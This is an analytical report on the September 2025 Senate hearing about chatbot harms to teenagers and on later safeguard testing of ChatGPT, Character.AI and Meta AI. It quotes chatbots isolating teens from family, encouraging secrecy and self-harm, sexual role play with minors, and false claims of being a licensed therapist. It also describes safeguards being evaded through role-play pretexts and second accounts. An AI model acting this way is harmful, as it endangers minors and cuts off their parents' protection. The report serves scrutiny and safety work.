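# The September 2025 Senate Hearing on AI Chatbots and Teen Deaths, and What the Companies Did Next

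## What the parents and experts told the Senate

On 16 September 2025, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on harm to teenagers from AI chatbots. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired it, and Richard Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Three parents and two experts testified under oath, and the session lasted a little under two hours. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it US lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety.

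Most of the parents' evidence concerned ChatGPT and Character.AI. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general-purpose assistant that people use for homework, writing and advice. Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, lets users talk with invented characters, including imitations of celebrities and characters that play a lover or a therapist. These characters are companion chatbots, which people design or use as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. By that definition, ChatGPT is also a companion chatbot once a teenager starts confiding in it. Robbie Torney, one of the two experts, also classifies it this way in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Torney runs the AI programmes of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The other expert, Mitch Prinstein, is chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association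 (APA).

All three parents had sued. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired the founders, in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III. A mother from East Texas, who used the name Jane Doe, sued the same defendants that December. Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Insurance Journal (2025) covered the Raines' case alongside wider complaints about the industry's treatment of young users.

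No company took part in the hearing. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Hawley says he invited the companies and asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone. The sworn evidence therefore comes from one side, and the companies' replies have to come from spokespeople and court filings. No court had ruled on the facts of the three cases, and the senators heard messages from the chat logs mixed with the families' allegations about what those messages did to their children.

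### Jane Doe's son

Doe's son is alive, though some press summaries overlooked him. The Associated Press report *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach,’ parents testify* (O'Brien, 2025) opened with parents whose teenagers had killed themselves.

The boy has autism. According to his mother's testimony, he downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it for ages 12 and up. His parents limited his screen time, set parental controls on his devices and kept him off social media. Doe said that within months her son, who had been sociable and used to hug her every night, withdrew to his room, stopped eating and washing, had daily panic attacks and began to harm himself. When she took his phone away, he attacked her. By the time of the hearing, he had spent about six months in residential treatment under constant watch.

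Hawley displayed enlarged excerpts from the boy's chats. In one, a character imitating a pop singer described its own self-harm as a secret between friends. In others, characters blamed his parents for his distress and advised him against showing them his injuries. Doe said that the boy had never harmed himself before, and that his first injuries dated from the same time as the pop singer character's message. The timing is some evidence that the chat influenced him, but Doe worked it out from screenshots about six months later, and earlier distress could also have shaped the chat.

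Her most serious accusation was that the chatbot had called killing his parents an understandable response to limits on screen time. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025) quotes what appears to be the same message. In it, the chatbot mentions children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and adds that this sort of thing "makes me understand a little bit why it happens". This is an alarming message for a product to send to a teenager, but it is less direct than Doe's paraphrase.

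Doe alleges that the app was mislabelled, with an age rating that indicated to parents it was safe, and also badly designed. In her written answers to senators, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published, she described a Character.AI filter that hides an offending reply but leaves the conversation open, so a child can keep asking for new replies until one gets through. She wanted independent testing before a product reaches children, and a right to take companies to open court.

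It was uncertain whether Doe's case would be heard in open court because Character.AI had moved it into arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial. Doe told the senators that the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which cap its liability at $100. Hawley then asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she said that was correct. Durbin and Senator Marsha Blackburn repeated the figure as an offer, while Futurism's *Safety Last* described it as a cap in the terms of use. A cap limits what a company would owe if it lost, while an offer is a proposal to settle. Character.AI's spokesperson told Belanger (2025), in *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*, that the company had never offered Doe $100 and had never argued that her claim was worth no more than that. Doe's lawyer, Meetali Jain, responded by citing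 the contract, which limits liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. There is good evidence for the clause, but the only public evidence of an offer is Doe's one-line assent to Hawley's question. She discussed the arbitration at length in her written answers but did not mention an offer.

She added in those answers that the arbitrator found the arbitration clause unenforceable against a minor ten months after she had sued. In the meantime, Character.AI had required her son to give a deposition from the treatment centre, against the advice of the staff there. By her account, it lasted no more than ten minutes.

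### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. Garcia told the subcommittee that over his last months, chatbots on Character.AI had drawn him into sexual role play while posing as romantic partners and even as a psychotherapist, falsely claiming to be licensed. He gave up hiking and fishing with the family, stayed in his room and fell behind at school. She attached examples of the sexual messages to her written statement.

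Garcia said that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that he was talking to a machine or that he should find a person to help him, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. On his last night he wrote that he could come home right now, and the character urged him to. Garcia found him minutes later. That exchange does not mention suicide, so its significance depends on the earlier conversation, including the suicidal thoughts that Garcia says he had already disclosed.

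Character.AI has pointed to a notice in its chats that characters are not real people. This answers part of Garcia's charge, but the characters' own messages can contradict the notice. Torney showed the committee a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to be real.

Garcia and the company also disagree about her access to Sewell's final messages. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read them but that she could not, because the company classed them as trade secrets. The spokesperson who spoke to Belanger denied that the company had ever refused Garcia her son's chats. Jain replied that only the legal team could see the last ones. The two accounts are mostly consistent if "access" includes access through a lawyer, though a parent is unlikely to mean that.

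Garcia called the death "the result of prolonged abuse by AI chatbots". A Florida court had already refused to dismiss her case, which means her claims could succeed if she proves them, but the judge did not rule on whether they were true. Her main request was that companies keep everyone under 18 off chatbot platforms through proper age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age, from a stated birthday to an identity check.

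### Adam Raine

*Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* (Carlton, 2025) reports that Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for chemistry, geometry and Spanish schoolwork in September 2024, and that by March 2025 he was using it four hours a day and writing about suicide. He died in April, aged 16. His parents had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, and when they got into his phone about a week after his death, they were looking for signs of bullying.

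Matthew Raine gave the hearing's most specific evidence when he read out messages from his son Adam's chats with ChatGPT. After Adam wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had seen only the side of him that Adam allowed, but that it had seen everything. Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". Raine told Hawley that he believes Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently. He said that in other messages it helped with the planning, offered to draft a note and encouraged Adam on his last night.

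Raine also said that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Both figures have been widely repeated, and both appear in the family's complaint. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) attributed the count to "our analysis of the chats", so it comes from one party to the lawsuit. The count also doesn't show how many mentions were harmful, because a message that recommends a suicide helpline mentions suicide too.

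Raine also said that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, ahead of a Google product. He cited "public reporting" for this claim in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The family did not have the test records, and a short test does not prove that a longer one would have caught the fault.

OpenAI presented its factual defence later, in its answer to the complaint. According to All Global News' *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months. It also said that he had broken the terms of use by getting round its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer accused OpenAI of deflecting blame.

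The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. In his written testimony, Matthew Raine describes ChatGPT "popping up cursory hotline resources" while it went on helping Adam. He complains that these crisis referrals (replies that direct a user at risk to a helpline, a professional or a trusted person) came inconsistently and never ended the conversation. Raine also says that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext Adam used to get past its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the charge that Adam circumvented the safeguards is much weaker. Settling the matter would require reading the full logs in sequence to see what followed each referral, but OpenAI filed its fuller transcripts under seal.

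Raine had one request for the company: guarantee that ChatGPT is safe, or withdraw GPT-4o.

### The mechanism the witnesses described

The three accounts follow a similar pattern. A teenager can reach the chatbot at any hour, its replies agree with him and mirror his mood, and he tells it more. At some point the replies begin to present the chatbot, in contrast to his family, as the one that understands him or is on his side, and the people who might notice something wrong see less of him. In Adam's case, the chatbot gave crisis referrals along the way, but the conversation continued.

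Torney wrote that safeguards might fail in long conversations because the growing history crowds the safety instructions out of the model's working memory, but he gave no measurements for this. His evidence on how chatbots behave came from tests that Common Sense Media ran with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, in which adults used accounts registered to invented 14-year-olds. They mainly tested Meta AI, which is built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook and which parents could not turn off. When testers clearly referred to suicide or self-harm, Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five. In some conversations, it planned a suicide together with the tester, and it raised the subject again unprompted in later ones. It also recommended weight-loss influencers to a tester who described an eating disorder. The *Washington Post* corroborated many of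 the results, and Torney's researchers were still getting harmful replies on 12 September, after Meta had said that it had fixed the problems.

Torney told the senators that Meta AI had given no crisis resources to an account that announced an immediate suicide. In the transcript he submitted, the chatbot tells the user to talk to someone but names no helpline or person. A lenient scorer might pass that reply, so the "one in five" figure depends on the scoring rule. His testimony includes neither that rule nor the number of conversations behind the figure, but planning a suicide with a user would fail under any rule. The tests do not measure how often real teenagers receive such replies.

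Torney said that three in four teens "are already using AI companions" and that only 37 per cent of parents know. The first figure overstates current use. The Common Sense Media survey behind it found that 72 per cent had used one at least once, and just over half used them regularly. *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) noted that about one in three had used them for social interaction or relationships. The 37 per cent comes from a different survey, published in 2024, about teenagers' use of AI in general. Durbin and Senator Katie Britt both repeated the two figures together.

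Prinstein explained why adolescents might be especially drawn to an agreeable chatbot. At puberty the brain regions that respond to attention and approval mature quickly, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses and weighs risks, does not fully mature until the mid-twenties. He described the result as "all gas pedal and weak brakes". A chatbot that praises and agrees gives teenagers unlimited approval. It also takes up time they would otherwise spend practising how to disagree, compromise and make up with other people. A teenager who finds friendships hard may retreat to the chatbot, get less practice, face more rejection and retreat again.

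The developmental science is old and well supported, but its application to chatbots is new. Prinstein acknowledged that several of his sources were preprints or preliminary data. For the link between companion chatbots and loneliness in adolescents, he cited an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults. The association is also cross-sectional, meaning it was measured at a single point in time, so it is equally consistent with lonely teenagers seeking out chatbots. For his claim that many young people trust AI more than their parents or teachers, he cited two works whose titles suggest they deal with social media use and early-childhood education.

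Hawley called the mechanism a deliberate strategy for profit, and Torney agreed. The closest thing to documentary evidence was leaked Meta guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Hawley conceded that Doe's and Garcia's sons had used another company's product.

### What the hearing could not show

The parents described children who started using a chatbot, changed, and then came to harm. They could not establish that the chatbot caused the change, and no witness with clinical knowledge of any of the three boys testified. Prinstein spoke about adolescents in general. When Britt asked him about long-term effects, he said that far more research was needed "because of course, AI just started". In *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* (2025), he put studies that follow children over many years at the top of his list of needed research.

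The three cases also can't show how common such harm is, because they came to notice through their bad outcomes. Matthew Raine cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Altman had multiplied the number of suicides worldwide by the rough share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT. This method would give the same figure whether ChatGPT prevented deaths, caused them or made no difference.

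None of this clears the companies. A court can hold a manufacturer responsible under product liability, the law on harm from defective products, without finding that the product was the only cause. The messages that the families quoted are also bad in themselves, whatever their effect. But *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley's office published two days after the hearing, described parents who had lost children to suicide "at the hands of AI chatbots", as if the question of cause were settled.

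### What the witnesses asked for

On the morning of the hearing, Altman published a post promising new protections for teenagers. Hawley held it up, remarked that it had "just coincidentally" appeared that day, and had Raine confirm the message in which ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family find out. "That's the company that today says, 'Ah, don't worry, we're going to do better,'" Hawley said. He proposed letting victims sue in front of a jury.

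The witnesses made more specific demands. Those listed below come from the hearing, their written testimony and their later written answers, including *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025). In those answers, Torney also rated OpenAI high, and Meta and Character.AI low, for cooperation with outside testers. A parental alert notifies a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when the company's system flags that the teenager may be in serious danger.

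| Witness | Asked of the companies | Asked of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe | Test before launch; recall defective products; stop exchanges about self-harm; send parental alerts at once and call in rescuers in a crisis | Third-party safety certification; a ban on forced arbitration for minors |
| Megan Garcia | Keep under-18s off chatbots through age assurance; release internal safety research | Rules against trying out untested products on children |
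| Matthew Raine | Guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o; refuse all talk of suicide and self-harm with minors; treat parental controls as a bare minimum | Testimony from Altman; mandatory safety testing; real penalties |
| Robbie Torney | No companion chatbots or emotional support for minors; robust age assurance; the strongest protections on by default | Liability for harm; compulsory testing and public reporting of failures; freedom for states to pass their own laws |
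| Mitch Prinstein | Frequent reminders that the user is talking to a machine; no chatbot "therapists"; less flattery and automatic agreement | Independent testing before release; a ban on selling minors' data; money for long-term research |

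## OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers and how they performed in tests

*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI posted on 26 August, three weeks before the hearing, describes two layers of protection in ChatGPT and how each could fail. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct suicidal users to a helpline, and separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) block replies that break the rules. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give the right helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. The classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious content was and failed to block it.

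OpenAI did not explain why the length of a conversation should matter. Part of the reason is probably that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, and safety training only makes some continuations more likely than others. After hundreds of messages, the conversation strongly influences the next reply, which tends to be intimate and compliant if the earlier ones were. If a growing history also crowds out the safety instructions, as Torney suggested at the hearing, that would add to the effect.

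OpenAI also left out how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards weakened, how often this happened, and what the company did when its classifiers detected a suicidal user. In his written answers to senators, Raine said the family believed that OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's chats internally, yet nobody had contacted them.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced an early fix that would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen to provoke failures. The accompanying chart covers requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm. Much of Raine's evidence was about how a chatbot gradually became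 Adam's closest confidant, which a model could still do while refusing every request for such instructions. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT warned that AI becomes less safe during extended conversations.

In the same October post, OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared GPT-5, the default model since August, with GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians found that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, nearly five months after Raine had asked the company to withdraw it.

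### What Altman promised

At the hearing, Hawley held up Altman's post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). Altman wrote that OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treat them as under 18 when in doubt. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even for creative writing. The rule on suicide would close off the pretext of inventing a character, which Adam had used, by Raine's account.

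If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. In August the company had said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

OpenAI's promise to contact parents was broader than the system it then built, which notifies only parents who have linked their accounts. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day as Altman's post, already limits the notices to moments of "acute distress".

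### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. A parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the link takes effect only if the teenager accepts. The teenager can unlink later, but the parent receives a notice. Linking turns on stricter content filters that only the parent can switch off. The parent can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and disable features such as voice and memory.

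OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how the company alerts parents. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification. An alert can therefore fail if the software misses the signs, a reviewer judges them less than acute, or the notice arrives too late. OpenAI expected some false alarms and said it preferred them to staying silent. It was still working out when to call the emergency services.

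Geoffrey Fowler, then a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, tested the controls immediately and published a column on 2 October headlined *I broke ChatGPT's new parental controls in minutes*. The settings apply to an account, so a teenager can avoid them by logging out or opening a second account. Later that month, Raine quoted the column to senators and called the new safeguards limited. He also thought it "offensive" to make parents responsible for the safety of a product whose design put users in danger. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, ran behavioural tests with a simulated teenager's account. Its *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* lists weak age assurance and delayed enforcement among the gaps.

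The controls also depend on families using them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* mentions "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no figure for it. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, warned that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

### Age prediction

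Teenagers can avoid most of these protections by registering as adults. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.

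When the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. An adult misclassified as under 18 can restore full access by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

Several of the signals take time to build, so the system is probably weakest on a new account. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident of someone's age, but it has not said how confident it needs to be.

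### The under-18 rules and ChatGPT for Teens

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and it tightened them the following August. Under these principles, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role play, even if mild, or help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. These rules address much of what the parents had described, but a model can break them.

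OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It is a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. It switches on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17, or when age prediction suggests the user is a minor. The launch added parental alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and homework features built around Study mode, which guides a student through a problem instead of solving it. OpenAI also began publishing results of under-18 safety tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

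### The October 2026 assessment

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, compares responses to more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half sent before the August launch and half after. Adults posed as teenagers on accounts registered mostly to ages 13 to 17. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers gave these to ChatGPT in both periods, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

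| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that: | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

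The Institute's main finding on crisis referrals is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four. This is based on the 74 per cent figure, which excludes advice to talk to a trusted adult. Under the broader meaning of crisis referral, which includes that advice, at least 94 per cent of replies sent the teenager to someone. But advice to talk to a trusted adult may be little use to a teenager who has no such adult or who needs help within minutes.

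The evidence that referrals got worse is mixed. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six replies and could be chance, because chatbots do not answer the same way every time. The fall in hotline referrals was larger and concentrated in a few subjects. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88 to 77 per cent, though the share offering any resource stayed at 88 per cent. The Institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen settings may not be the cause.

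The share of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question also fell after the launch, from nearly all to 13 per cent. Before the launch, ChatGPT often used these questions to check whether the user was in immediate danger.

The Youth AI Safety Institute requires a product to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures because, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a miss can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms tested: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality, which covers psychosis and mania. It failed because it did not point users to help often enough. It generally did not help them to harm themselves, though official category names such as "facilitating disordered eating" could suggest that it did.

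In the tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound. It was less consistent when testers did not explicitly call the exchange role play. When one asked whether it was cheating on her, it answered as a partner would. It also declined to narrate a violent scene and then did so anyway. When a tester mentioned that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch.

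#### The missing alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. On one linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were turned on.

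OpenAI replied that alerts take about three hours to start working on newly linked accounts, and it updated its help page to mention this. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, reports that the company also said most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The Youth AI Safety Institute said some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others had not. It did not say how many were in each group, so it is unclear how many of the missing alerts the delay could explain. It would be a serious failure if even a few accounts linked for more than three hours sent no alerts, though a few cases would not be enough to reliably estimate how often alerts fail.

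Alerts did arrive on two older accounts. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on how alarming any one message is. That is possible, but the older accounts were also paid, while the new ones were free, and the hundreds of prompts on the older accounts had given the software many more chances to detect a problem.

One of these older accounts is the source of the widely repeated figure in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The figure does not imply 448 failures, because the psychiatrists judged only 251 of the prompts to warrant a crisis resource, and some of those concerned conditions that the alerts do not claim to cover. One alert can also cover many messages, since parents don't need a separate email for each. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing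 how many separate crises should have led to an alert and how many did. One of the two alerts concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating, and each came within an hour of testing on its subject. A better criticism is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was followed by another as the conversations continued. The other account received its two alerts before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

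#### Accounts registered to adults

The testers also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as middle-school homework and puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen experience.

In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that age prediction relies on several signals by design and can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The seven-day test showed that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version, and the testers saw no sign of the interim protections. The test was too short to show that age prediction never works.

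OpenAI also disputed the referral results, saying that its own larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the same period. Both claims could be true, because the Institute measured how often ChatGPT gave a referral in reply to a fixed set of prompts. The total number of hotline displays can rise just because more teenagers use ChatGPT or bring up a crisis.

The Institute takes money from philanthropy and from technology companies, including some whose products it tests. Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI, as the Associated Press noted, and the group advised OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls. Those ties are less of a worry because the verdict was not favourable. The assessment is not fully independent of the earlier *Washington Post* test, because Fowler now works with the Institute. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it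 with 4,000 prompts*, urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can show that the protections work.

### Why alerts are hard to tune

Any alert system has to balance missed crises against false alarms, which is harder when crises are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers may differ.

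As an illustration, suppose this rate holds for 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts, so that 150 of them show signs of suicidal intent in a week. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of those at risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (both figures are invented). It would catch 135 of the 150 but also flag about 1,000 other teenagers, so only about 12 per cent of its flags would be right. A stricter setting might cut the false flags to 100 but catch only 90 of the 150. Nearly half of the flags would then be right, but the detector would miss 60 teenagers instead of 15.

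A teenager whose parents receive a false alarm may stop confiding in anyone, and some parents are themselves the danger. One of the testers' invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him, so it is not clear that alerting him would have been right. In August 2025 OpenAI suggested letting teenagers choose a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. The version described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) is for adults.

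People also disagree about what should set off an alert. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) describes 26 interviews in which parents and experts looked at real conversations between young people and companion chatbots. Parents treated a single mention of suicide as high risk and favoured broader oversight, while experts looked for patterns over time and preferred to involve others only in a crisis.

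This does little to excuse the misses testers found. Their messages were explicit from the first few exchanges, whereas rarity makes it hard to judge ambiguous ones. OpenAI also has people review what the software flags, so the 1,000 false flags in the example would mostly take up reviewers' time and need not reach parents. The company had also said in 2025 that it would rather alert a parent wrongly than stay silent. If the three-hour linking delay accounts for some of the missing alerts, that is a separate problem that OpenAI could have told parents about at launch.

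The arithmetic is even less of an excuse for the missed crisis referrals, because a needless hotline number does far less harm than a needless call to a parent. It can still do some harm, since a teenager who sees such advice too often may stop reading it. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that needed none.

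## How Character.AI and Meta restricted teenagers' access, and what testers found

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added protections for them. Character.AI and Meta also started by adding protections, but later restricted teenagers' access. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, meaning free conversation with a chatbot character, with no fixed task or story. Two months later, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

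A chatbot's protections have to hold in every conversation, which is hard to ensure. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* points out that a chatbot, unlike a video site, has no existing material that someone could rate by age. Blocking teenagers from chats avoids this problem, but it works only if the company knows who is a teenager, and it gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) contrasts blocking with "safer defaults", such as limits on notifications, which users may have less incentive to bypass if the product stays enjoyable. Torney told senators in October 2025 that determined children could get past companies' age gates in minutes.

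### Character.AI before the ban

Character.AI added most of its early safeguards after the first lawsuits. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) describes a separate model for teenagers, designed to steer away from sensitive or suggestive replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the platform showed a helpline link if a conversation touched on suicide or self-harm, and gave all users a reminder after an hour of chat. From March 2025 a parent could receive a weekly email listing the teenager's favourite characters and the time spent with each, but only if the teenager found the setting and entered the parent's address.

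Character.AI required users to be at least 13, but until the autumn of 2025 it relied on the birthday they typed in. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that characters no longer available on accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds still worked on an adult account. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found the guardrails easy to circumvent even on teen accounts.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes those accounts more fully. The advocacy group's adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose ten popular characters, talked to each for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. They then had longer conversations with the 26 characters that engaged most actively. In about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies.

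| Type of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | An adult character proposed hiding a romance from a 14-year-old's parents |
| Emotional manipulation | 173 | A therapist character claimed to be a real person with years of training |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested staging a kidnapping to fool a 13-year-old's parents |
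| Mental health risks | 58 | A character advised a 13-year-old to stop taking her antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A character called a transgender pupil "it" |

The total is a poor guide to what an ordinary teenager would encounter. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, and their definition of harm ranged from excessive praise to simulated sex. They also did not say how many replies they received in all, so the harmful share is unknown. But the worst examples are serious under any definition, and they came from accounts for which the researchers had given a child's age both at registration and in the chat.

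The filters worked some of the time. When a researcher posing as a 13-year-old described harming herself, the platform blocked the message and offered a helpline. When she then used a slang term for self-harm, the character replied that it sounded nice. In other chats, a filter stopped a sexual message but the romance continued, so blocking single messages did little where the whole conversation was the problem.

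One such exchange resurfaced in the company's bankruptcy. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a public court filing that quotes a character called Kai, supposedly aged 21, talking to a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. After a filter blocked a message during a sexual exchange, Kai urged her to move to a private chat, although the chat was already private. The conversation was one of ParentsTogether Action's, and the group published its report in September 2025, before the hearing, describing the sign-up process as it stood that August. The exchange therefore predates the ban and isn't evidence that the ban failed.

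### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit as the date approached. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Nolan (2025) reports that the company cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats and said it wanted to set a precedent for the industry. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also pointed to unanswered questions about the long-term effects of talking to chatbots. The company was facing several lawsuits at the time, including Garcia's.

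Teenagers could still read their old Character.AI chats and make videos and stories with characters. In "Stories", users make choices that steer the plot, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. This format makes a character less likely to become a confidant, but Hwb still considers Character.AI unsuitable for under-18s because characters can use sexual or violent language.

Garcia had asked companies to keep under-18s off chatbot platforms. Character.AI's ban did not go that far, but it removed the feature through which her son had formed his attachment, and it went further than anything OpenAI did. It is harder to judge whether the company met her other condition, proper age assurance.

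Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age from the kinds of characters they choose and other data from the site and third parties. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, adults whom the model mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, the company OpenAI also uses, for instance with a government ID. The model would presumably have trouble spotting a teenager who registers as an adult and picks characters that adults like.

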